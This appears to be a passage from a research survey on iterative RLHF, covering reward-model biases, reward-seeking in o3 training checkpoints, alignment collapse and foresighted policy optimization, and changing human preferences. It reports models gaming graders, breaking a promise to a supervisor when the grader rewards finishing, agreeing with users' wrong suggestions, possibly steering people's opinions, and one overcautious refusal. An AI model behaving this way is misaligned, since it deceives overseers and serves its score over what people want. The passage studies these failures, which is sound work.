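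Some of these biases seem to begin as small imbalances in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons that the reward models were trained on. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet the five features in the rewritten pairs had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Training the reward models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

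Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a padded correct answer. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy trained against the older reward model in one round and a newer one in the next could become wordy and then too brief, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

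All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model, on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases without retraining. For example, they found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. The method worked for the biases involving length and uncertainty, and it hardly changed accuracy on a general benchmark. It failed for agreement with the user, because any correction large enough to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones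 or caused other harm.

Neither group trained a policy over several rounds to see how far it would pick up these biases. The clearest evidence that they build up is that answers grow longer in the self-judging loops. None of the remedies for the other kinds of drift is enough here. Restarting the policy removes the biases it has learned, but training with the same judge will bring them back, and old comparisons may contain the imbalance that biased the judge. New human choices help if people reject the exaggerated answers, but retraining a judge can also reinforce its errors.

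### Reward-seeking during a single training run

All four kinds of drift change some measurable property of the answers. A model could also keep giving the answers people want while its reason for giving them changes. For example, it could become *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader (the program that scores its answers) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions, so developers can't use ordinary ratings to tell the two apart.

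In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a model's beliefs about its grader from that of its beliefs about its developer. To change these beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A large difference between the copies' behavior means that beliefs about the grader outweigh beliefs about the developer.

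They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained its abilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents discuss honesty, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that this made the models more honest in general, so the difference between their rates is more informative than either rate alone. A second test used harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers grew during the run, though the strength of the trend varied. Its choices between two authorities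 that were not graders changed comparatively little.

These are stages of one continuous run, not rounds with new feedback, so the experiment shows an effect of longer training and doesn't test repeated rounds. The result still matters for training in rounds, because a new judge would not necessarily correct a reward-seeking model. The model could learn what the new judge rewards and get good ratings again, while its behaviour where it expects no judge remained unchecked.

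Reward-seeking may not appear in every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

The variety of the training tasks may explain such differences. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which a habit spreads if it earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates. If there is only one task, all 1,000 give practice in a trick specific to that task. If the updates are spread over 100 tasks, only ten give practice in each specific trick, but all 1,000 can still give practice in a habit that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader wants. More varied training therefore favours the general habit, provided that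 practice on one task carries over to others and the habit offers some advantage in skill. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve a reward-seeking approach to it, which its author considers unrealistic.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers often add new kinds of prompts from round to round, partly to prevent forgetting and loss of variety. If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* holds for preference training, adding these prompts could also make reward-seeking more likely.

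## How retraining the judge can reinforce its errors

When a developer retrains the judge in every round, the policy writes the answers that the judge learns from. The policy therefore affects its own future scores, but ordinary training adjusts the policy as if the judge were fixed. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that this omission can cause *alignment collapse*, a failure in which the policy learns to give answers that the judge overrates, the judge retrains on those answers, and the new judge rewards further errors instead of what people want.

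This can happen even if every new label is correct. The labels help only if the judge can fit them all at once.

### A judge that can only fit a straight line

In the earlier word-length example, quality peaked at 200 words. After a new label was added at 600 words, the straight-line judge went from scoring long answers higher to scoring short ones higher. The new line, $1.33 - 0.0070w$, scores a 200-word answer at −0.07, although its quality is 1, and an almost empty answer at 1.33, although its quality is about 0. The policy therefore switches to the shortest answers it can write.

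Another round doesn't fix this, because quality peaks at 200 words and a straight line can't peak there. If the judge keeps its old labels, the low label at 600 words keeps the line sloping downwards, however many near-empty answers people label. If the judge learns only from the newest answers, the line slopes upwards, since quality rises with length among very short answers, and the policy goes back to writing long answers.

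A policy that changed more slowly could still reach 200 words. If each round changed the length by only a few words and the judge learned only from current answers, the judge's line would slope upwards while answers were shorter than 200 words and downwards while they were longer. Collapse therefore depends on the size of the policy's steps as well as on the judge.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that a judge that scores answers by a weighted sum of several features can stay wrong permanently. Suppose only accuracy matters, but the first judge gives flattery half as much weight as accuracy. The policy's best answer then contains half as much flattery as accuracy. When a label shows that the score was too high, the update shrinks both weights in the same proportion, so flattery keeps half the weight of accuracy in every later round. The labels can't separate the two features because they always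 appear in the same proportion. The proof assumes that the policy writes exactly one answer per round, but a language model's answers vary, which would help the judge tell the features apart.

### The game between policy and judge

The derivation treats training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with weights $\theta$, is the leader, and the judge, with weights $\phi$, is the follower. $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the usual objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty. $L(\theta,\phi)$ is the judge's average error on the policy's answers. To keep the algebra simple, assume that people give each answer its true score $U(x,y)$ instead of comparing two answers. The judge's response and the policy's full objective are then

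$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\theta,\phi), \qquad F(\theta) = J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

A small change to the policy affects $F$ in two ways. It changes the answers, and it changes the judge that will score them:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

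Ordinary training uses only the first term. To find what each answer contributes to the second, let $\ell(x,y;\phi)$ be the judge's error on one answer and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\phi$. Giving that answer slightly more weight in the judge's training data moves the judge's weights in the direction $I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$. Let $\bar g$ be the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ over the policy's answers, which is the direction that raises the policy's average score fastest. The full gradient is then the same as an ordinary policy gradient with the *effective reward*

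$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

The second part measures how much training the judge on this answer would change the policy's average score.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the judge can only give every answer the same score, and the policy writes answers with true scores of 1 and 0 equally often. The judge's score settles at 0.5, so ordinary training favors neither answer. But extra good answers raise the common score, and extra bad ones lower it. The steering part is therefore +0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one. Adding these to the judge's 0.5 gives effective rewards of 1 and 0, which match the true scores.

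The straight-line judge works similarly, because a line fitted by least squares always matches the average of its training data. If the judge trains only on the current policy's answers, the policy's average score equals its true average quality, and maximising $F$ without a KL penalty leads to 200 words even though no line peaks there. Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee this match, because comparisons don't determine the average score. The effective reward for comparisons otherwise has the same form, with the steering part averaged over the other answer in the pair.

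The steering term disappears if the judge can represent the true scores exactly and has enough varied data. The judge then learns the same scores whatever the policy writes, and ordinary training follows the right gradient. The argument therefore applies to judges that are too simple or have too little data.

### Foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds the steering part to the training objective with a weight $\gamma$. Computing it exactly requires inverting $H$, which has a row and a column for every weight in the judge. The practical version leaves out $H$ and considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. With numerical labels, it adds

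$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

to the judge's score. This lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. The table applies it to the straight-line judge as it was before the label at 600 words, with length measured in hundreds of words and $\gamma = 0.1$.

| Answer length (words) | True quality | Judge's score | Corrected score |
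|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 600 | −3.00 | 3.19 | −19.71 |

The corrected score peaks at about 220 words. But calculating it requires the true quality of every answer, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need a judge.

A *lookahead* version estimates the judge's error from the judge's last update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the old judge probably overrated the answer, so the correction lowers the score further. For numerical scores, the correction is the new score minus the old one. People still label the judge's training data, but training the policy requires no other access to their preferences.

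In the straight-line example, this version would make the error worse. The label at 600 words raised the score of a near-empty answer from 0.19 to 1.33, so the correction would raise it again. The estimate assumes that an answer's score changed because the judge trained on that answer, but here the score changed because of a label on a very different answer.

### The ten-dimensional simulation

In Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation, an answer is a point with ten coordinates, and true quality peaks sharply at a single point. The judge is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each of the 4,000 rounds adds five labelled points, and the judge learns from the latest 50. Ordinary training moved the policy towards the peak at first, then away from it. FPO with access to the true quality brought the policy close to the peak, and the result held over five random seeds.

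Two simpler changes also helped. Widening the judge's layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse under ordinary training. Keeping every label from the run let the ordinary policy approach the peak too, although increasing the memory from one label to 500 didn't reliably help. This fits the theory, since both changes address a judge with too little capacity or data. A developer may therefore not need the correction.

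The theory assumes that the judge's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so that each policy leads to one best judge. The researchers checked this assumption at 81 points during a simulated run, and it failed at all of them. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version that uses $H$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical directions). This supports the simplification but not the theory, because both versions come from the same derivation.

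### The language-model test

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary training taught it to imitate the answer the judge scored highest, and FPO taught it to imitate the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared how the trained models answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

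| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The evidence for the lookahead version, the only one a developer could use, is weak. Its win rate falls to 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the test can't show how much results vary between runs.

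The larger gain is hard to interpret because the "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the words. The policy started as the same model, so the correction favoured answers that the starting model would have given, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The experiment didn't compare the results with a policy trained directly on the true preferences, or with the starting model, so FPO may have improved the model or only limited the damage from training.

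Some of the winning model's answers also look overcautious. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the ordinary model correctly answered that none do, while the FPO model with true preferences declined to answer. Qwen's instructions were to punish confident falsehoods, which could favour this kind of caution.

This experiment retrained only the judge's last layer. That brings the test closer to the theory's assumption of strong convexity, but it also limits the judge's capacity, which makes collapse more likely. The result may not hold for large judges whose weights are all retrained.

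### When foresight gives a reason to cheat

The effective reward favours any answer that would raise the policy's future scores, whether or not the judge becomes more accurate. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the danger with the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that becoming a banker is easier and gives a reward of 10 instead of 1. A child who plans ahead therefore asks the mother and learns nothing about which career is better.

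Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the learner's own actions change, on average, which goal it learns. Retraining a judge with too little capacity is riggable, since its final scores depend on the answers it is trained on. If the labels are honest numerical scores and the judge is fitted by least squares, the policy gains nothing by influencing the judge this way, because its average score always matches the true average. This guarantee doesn't hold when the labels are comparisons. The simplified FPO correction is safer than the exact one here, at least for numerical labels, because it directly penalises overrated answers.

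*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) recommends the opposite of FPO, designing training so that a learner behaves as if it had no incentive to change its own future data. Ordinary training does roughly this by leaving out the steering term. FPO puts the term back, which is defensible while the policy can affect only which answers people judge. If the policy could also affect people's opinions, the term would reward it for doing so.

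### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also start from a judge that can't fit every answer, but they change the judge's training instead of the policy's. They retrain the judge on the original comparisons and give each pair the weight

$$\frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

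where $\pi_1$ is the model that wrote the answers and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. A pair counts four times as much if both answers have become twice as probable. Suppose the straight-line judge's original data also included a few answers of 250 and 350 words, with qualities of 0.94 and 0.44. Once the policy wrote answers of about that length, these labels would dominate and the line would slope downwards, as it should. Like the earlier offline method that reweights old comparisons, this one can't help where the old data contain no answers.

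On a summarisation task, with a larger reward model used in place of people, three stages of this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries to 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 79.8% and 64.9%, each from a single run.

Much of the gain seems to come from making the latest policy the new reference at each stage, which is a separate part of the method. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and moving the reference without retraining the judge reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly. This reduces a factor of a million to 1.014. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training also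 helped, but didn't match the full method.

### Whether large judges would also fail

Wolf and colleagues' four-round study found that the judge's scores came closer to the true ones over the rounds. This seems to contradict alignment collapse, but the study mostly describes different conditions from Gauthier and colleagues' study. Wolf and colleagues' best setting kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy in every round, while Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation kept only the latest 50 labels and continued from the last policy.

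Evidence from a larger model suggests that errors can move instead of disappearing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write a counsellor's replies, using a judge based on psychologists' preferences. The scores the judge gave kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay".

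The team then retrained the judge on its original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that marked down this and other habits. A policy trained against the new judge rose and fell on the benchmark as before, but most of its bad habits were different. However, the added comparisons contained no new human judgments. Language models had identified the habits, and the old judge had scored all the preferred answers highly, so some of its errors may have carried over. Adding penalties for new habits during the policy's training worked better with both judges.

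Repeated training can also become unstable when the judge makes no errors. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a policy that mostly writes A can move to C, then to B, then back to A. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that, even when the exact preference probabilities are known, such oscillations can occur if updates are large and most comparisons involve the policy's own answers. They also identify settings that guarantee stability.

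Researchers could test whether the steering term matters for large models by replacing people with a much larger, fixed reward model, which would also rule out these cycles. They would train all the weights of judges of several sizes, keep the number of new comparisons per round equal, and run ten or more rounds with several seeds. They would train some policies the ordinary way and others with lookahead FPO. After each round, they would measure the judge's error on the next policy's answers, comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If the error under ordinary training shrinks towards zero as the judges get larger, limited capacity is the main problem, and developers can solve it with larger judges and more data. If the error persists with the largest judges and FPO removes it, ordinary training is seriously flawed because it ignores the policy's influence on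 its judge.

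## When people's preferences change and when their answers only vary

The experiments on drift and on retrained judges kept preferences fixed, usually by replacing people with a program. With real people, new labels may disagree with old ones, and the developer has to work out whether anyone's preferences have changed.

Suppose raters choose between a shorter and a longer answer. Let $p_{i,t}(q\mid c)$ be the probability that person $i$, at time $t$ and under instructions $c$, picks the shorter answer in comparison $q$, which consists of one prompt and two fixed answers. *Preference change* is a lasting change in this probability, for the same person, comparison and instructions, that happens because the person has come to want something different. The developer sees only the overall share of choices for the shorter answer:

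$$S_t = \sum_i \sum_q w_t(i)\, m_t(q)\, p_{i,t}(q\mid c_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $w_t(i)$ is the share of judgments that come from person $i$, $m_t(q)$ is the share that concern comparison $q$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is chance error. $S_t$ changes when people want something different, but it can also change by chance, because different people make the judgments, or because the instructions, prompts or answers are different.

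### Noise in one person's answers

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This rose to 74% when their first preference had been strong and fell to 59% when it had been slight. The overall rate of 68% could occur even if no one's preferences changed, because someone with a constant 80% chance of picking one answer over the other will make the same choice twice $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time.

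Some answers express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same routine chatbot greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Averaging does not always remove this noise. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

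Another person in the study rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. This case is harder because a reasonable person could find the answer either balanced or evasive. Two ratings can't show whether the rater moved from one view to the other or goes back and forth between them. Several more ratings could, since they would stay near the new value if the change were lasting.

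### A different group of raters

Suppose 80% of nurses and 40% of students prefer short answers. If three quarters of the raters in January are nurses and the rest are students, 70% of choices will favour short answers. If those proportions are reversed in June, only 50% will, although nobody has changed their mind. Following the same raters over time avoids this problem, as does weighting each group by its share of the model's users.

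The right response is less clear when new users replace old ones. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites survey research which found that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. No individual has to change for this to happen, so it isn't preference change as defined above. But a model that serves the whole public should still follow the shift, because the public now wants something different. A developer should ignore a change in the mix of hired raters if the users haven't changed in the same way.

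Weighting also fails if the groups understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal the difference.

### New instructions to raters

In Anthropic's first RLHF project, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model learned to dodge such requests. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The tests included two older models, one trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness and the other on feedback about helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues say the new instruction is why the two models' harmlessness scores did not differ more. Workers presumably chose the first model's evasive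 replies less often than they would have under the old instructions. The paper doesn't compare votes on the same replies under both sets of instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

It is also unclear whose preference the new votes recorded. Some workers may have disliked evasive replies all along, while others may have done as Anthropic asked. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question. A developer can measure the effect of an instruction by giving the old version to a random half of the raters and the new version to the other half in the same week.

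### New kinds of prompts and answers

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,000 prompts from the chat histories of 52 people. Among their subjective personal questions, requests for a judgment or decision became more common over time relative to requests for information or help in thinking. Suppose raters prefer a direct answer to "Should I quit my job?" and a list of considerations for "What should I think about before quitting?" As the first kind of question becomes more common, they will choose direct answers more often, even if their choice for each prompt stays the same.

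This is a borderline case, because people who start asking for verdicts want something new from a chatbot. The definition still helps the developer decide which labels to collect. If raters judge the old comparisons as they did before, the old reward model remains valid for those prompts, and the developer needs new labels only for the new kinds of prompts.

### Repeated choices about kidney patients

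Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ruled out most of these explanations by giving the same people the same cases several times. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes.

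The results cover 404 of the 1,410 participants, those who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average and spanned up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients so that people would not recognise the repeated cases.

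On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to a repeated case differed from that person's usual answer. The rate was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the features were more evenly divided. People who weighed more features or took longer to decide were less consistent, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These percentages don't show whether a person's preference changed or their answers only varied. Suppose two people each see the same case ten times over five sessions. One picks patient A in the first four sessions and patient B both times in the last. The other picks B once in the first session and once in the fourth, and A the rest of the time. Both depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, but only the first seems to have changed their mind.

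Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and adjusted the agreement for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the adjusted agreement is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which constant noise would not cause, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

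The researchers then divided the participants at the median on each measure:

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from each session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
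| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

Neural networks that were each trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first. The difference was 5 points for a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model was less accurate than the personal networks for every group.

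For the last group, predictions also got worse with time. The researchers trained personal models on one session and tested them on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, the error rate rose significantly as people answered more questions. Constant noise would make the error high from the start but wouldn't make it rise. This rise is the study's best evidence that some people changed how they chose, although it doesn't show why.

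### Fatigue or a considered change

Keswani and colleagues looked for causes by measuring how evenly each person's choices depended on the eight features. The two groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired and saved effort by looking only at what mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what they cared about, as people often do when they make many similar choices. A model should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but both produce the same choices.

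People whose answers and models were both unstable responded faster than people whose answers varied but whose models were stable, which suggests less deliberation. Because this is a difference between groups, it can't show whether a particular person was tired on a particular day.

Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and their choices was largest for the people with the most stable answers, who relied on few features but said that more mattered. Asking people for their reasons adds information that their choices lack, but their accounts may be wrong.

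Comparing the start of each session with its end would be a partial test. If people use fewer features only towards the end, fatigue is the likely cause. If they still use fewer when they return rested, a considered change is more plausible. Even then, the study can't show how preferences about AI answers change over months, because it involved members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a few days.

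### Rising standards for AI answers

A longer record comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose one, call a tie or vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions stayed the same. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17%, rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The researchers then tested other explanations for the rise.

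| Votes compared | Explanation tested | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same voter and same pair of models, over a month apart | Different raters | 2.30 |
| Easy English prompts only | Harder prompts | 1.30 |
| Votes between changes to the voting page | New interface | 1.03 to 2.61 |

The rise remained after accounting for each of these explanations. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. People had become harder to satisfy without changing how they ranked the models.

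A general rise in standards would hardly affect a reward model trained on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from before and after the rise would treat two different standards as one. Votes on unchanged models can correct for this. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

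The data suggest that people grew used to better models. But model quality rose almost steadily over time, so the data can't rule out other influences that grew over the same months. People may also have been reading more closely without raising their standards. The checks on voters and prompts are imperfect because the log identifies voters by network address and doesn't include the text of the prompts.

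In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some had a version that tried to build a relationship with them, and others had a more distant one. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions throughout the month. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would therefore overestimate how engaging people would find the relationship-seeking versions later.

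In *Tailored to you* (2026), another study with repeated sessions, people rated their chatbot as more competent and useful over time. Whether ratings rise or fall may therefore depend on which quality people rate and whether they know the chatbot. Both studies used new conversations each time, so some of the change in ratings may come from new prompts and answers.

### Which preference should count

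Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for comments on drafts. In January the writer picks blunt comments over gentle ones 70% of the time, and by June only 30%. The change is lasting, and the chatbot didn't cause it. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a model should follow the earlier preference, the later one, a combination of the two, or neither.

The earlier preference deserves more weight if the writer formed it carefully and the later choices reflect tiredness. People also sometimes want to bind their future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Fernando, who can commit part of his pension to charity now, although he expects to prefer leaving the money to his children once he retires. But old wishes can come to matter less. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's examples, wanted for years to be a musician but now wants only to study physics, and it would be odd to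 tell her to join a band because she used to want to.

One reason to follow the later preference is that it belongs to the person who will read the answers, and experience may have improved it. But people may approve of a change only because it altered their values. Pettigrew discusses this objection in connection with nudges, which steer people's decisions without forcing them. The objection is more serious when the model itself causes the change. For example, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that sharing emotions with an AI makes people more likely to choose an AI again.

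Pettigrew's answer is to use a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares this to a moral duty to others, since our decisions affect our future selves and our past selves may have made sacrifices that benefit us now. For a language model, though, an average can produce a preference the person never had. If a developer pools equal numbers of the writer's January and June choices, each kind of comment wins half the time. The reward model then gives both the same score, although the writer was never indifferent. Averaging the scores from the two periods is also a problem because a Bradley-Terry score shows how consistently someone chooses, not how much they care.

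The remaining option is the preference the writer would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants from goals, identity and values, and argue that AI should support changes that people endorse on reflection. These layers can conflict, as in Pettigrew's example of Giang, who prefers seriousness to frivolity but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people underestimated how often they asked chatbots for personal judgments and decisions. After seeing a report on their use, many were dissatisfied and planned to ask less often. A developer could not have detected this from their everyday use.

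But a developer who wants to train on reflective preferences has to decide how long people should reflect, what information they should have and who should provide it. Each choice could affect the result. In Cheng and colleagues' study, for example, the report itself may have prompted some of the dissatisfaction.

Asking people to reflect on their choices seems more useful for settling conflicts than for labelling every answer. When a person's old and new choices disagree on something important, the developer can show the person both and ask which they stand by and why. For minor matters such as length or tone, it is usually reasonable to follow the most recent preference that has lasted, since a mistake does little harm and the person can easily change their mind again.

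## How a training loop follows a change in preferences

When people's preferences change, running more rounds won't by itself make the model follow them. If the reward model was frozen in January, the tenth round still rewards January's preferences. A fixed constitution has the same effect. A language model told to prefer the more thorough answer will keep doing so after users start to want short ones. To follow the change, the developer has to add fresh human judgments or a new written standard to the loop, then decide how much weight to give the old material.

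### How much old labels should count

Suppose a developer collects the same number of comparisons each round, and each comparison asks a person to choose between a concise answer and a long one. People choose the concise answer 30% of the time in each of the first four rounds and 70% of the time in the fifth.

| Weight given to the batches | Estimated support for concise answers | How often the best policy is concise |
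|---|---|---|
| All five equal | 38% | 0.7% |
| Halved for each round of age | 51% | 56% |
| Latest batch only | 70% | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) and a reference model that gives each answer half the time. Under these assumptions, a developer who counts all labels equally gets a model that almost never gives the answer most people now want.

In the middle row, the latest batch supplies 52% of the total weight. If support stays at 70%, the halving estimate rises to 60% with the next batch and 65% with the one after. The equal-weighting estimate doesn't pass 50% until five batches are at the new level.

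The latest batch gives the right answer here, but it is the noisiest source. Its estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points with 20 labels on the topic, and about 1.4 points with 1,000. The next table shows the typical (root mean square) error of each method in percentage points, including error from both chance and out-of-date labels. Support in the four earlier batches is always 30%.

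| Support in the latest batch | Labels per batch | All equal | Halved by age | Latest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 20 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| 35% | 20 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 35% | 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 32.3 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

Keeping all the data is best when the target is fixed, as Wolf and colleagues found with their unchanging gold model. It is also best when the target has moved only slightly and labels are scarce. Discarding old data is better once the change is large compared with the chance error. A developer may therefore want to discard old data quickly for a topic with thousands of new labels and keep it longer for a topic with twenty.

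### Discounting inside DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build this kind of discounting into DPO. They give the Bradley-Terry formula a date, so that the score $r(x,y,t)$ of an answer can differ from one time step to the next. The policy should match the scores at the present time, $T$. Each comparison $i$ carries the time step $t_i$ at which someone made it, and the loss becomes

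$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - h_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big)$$

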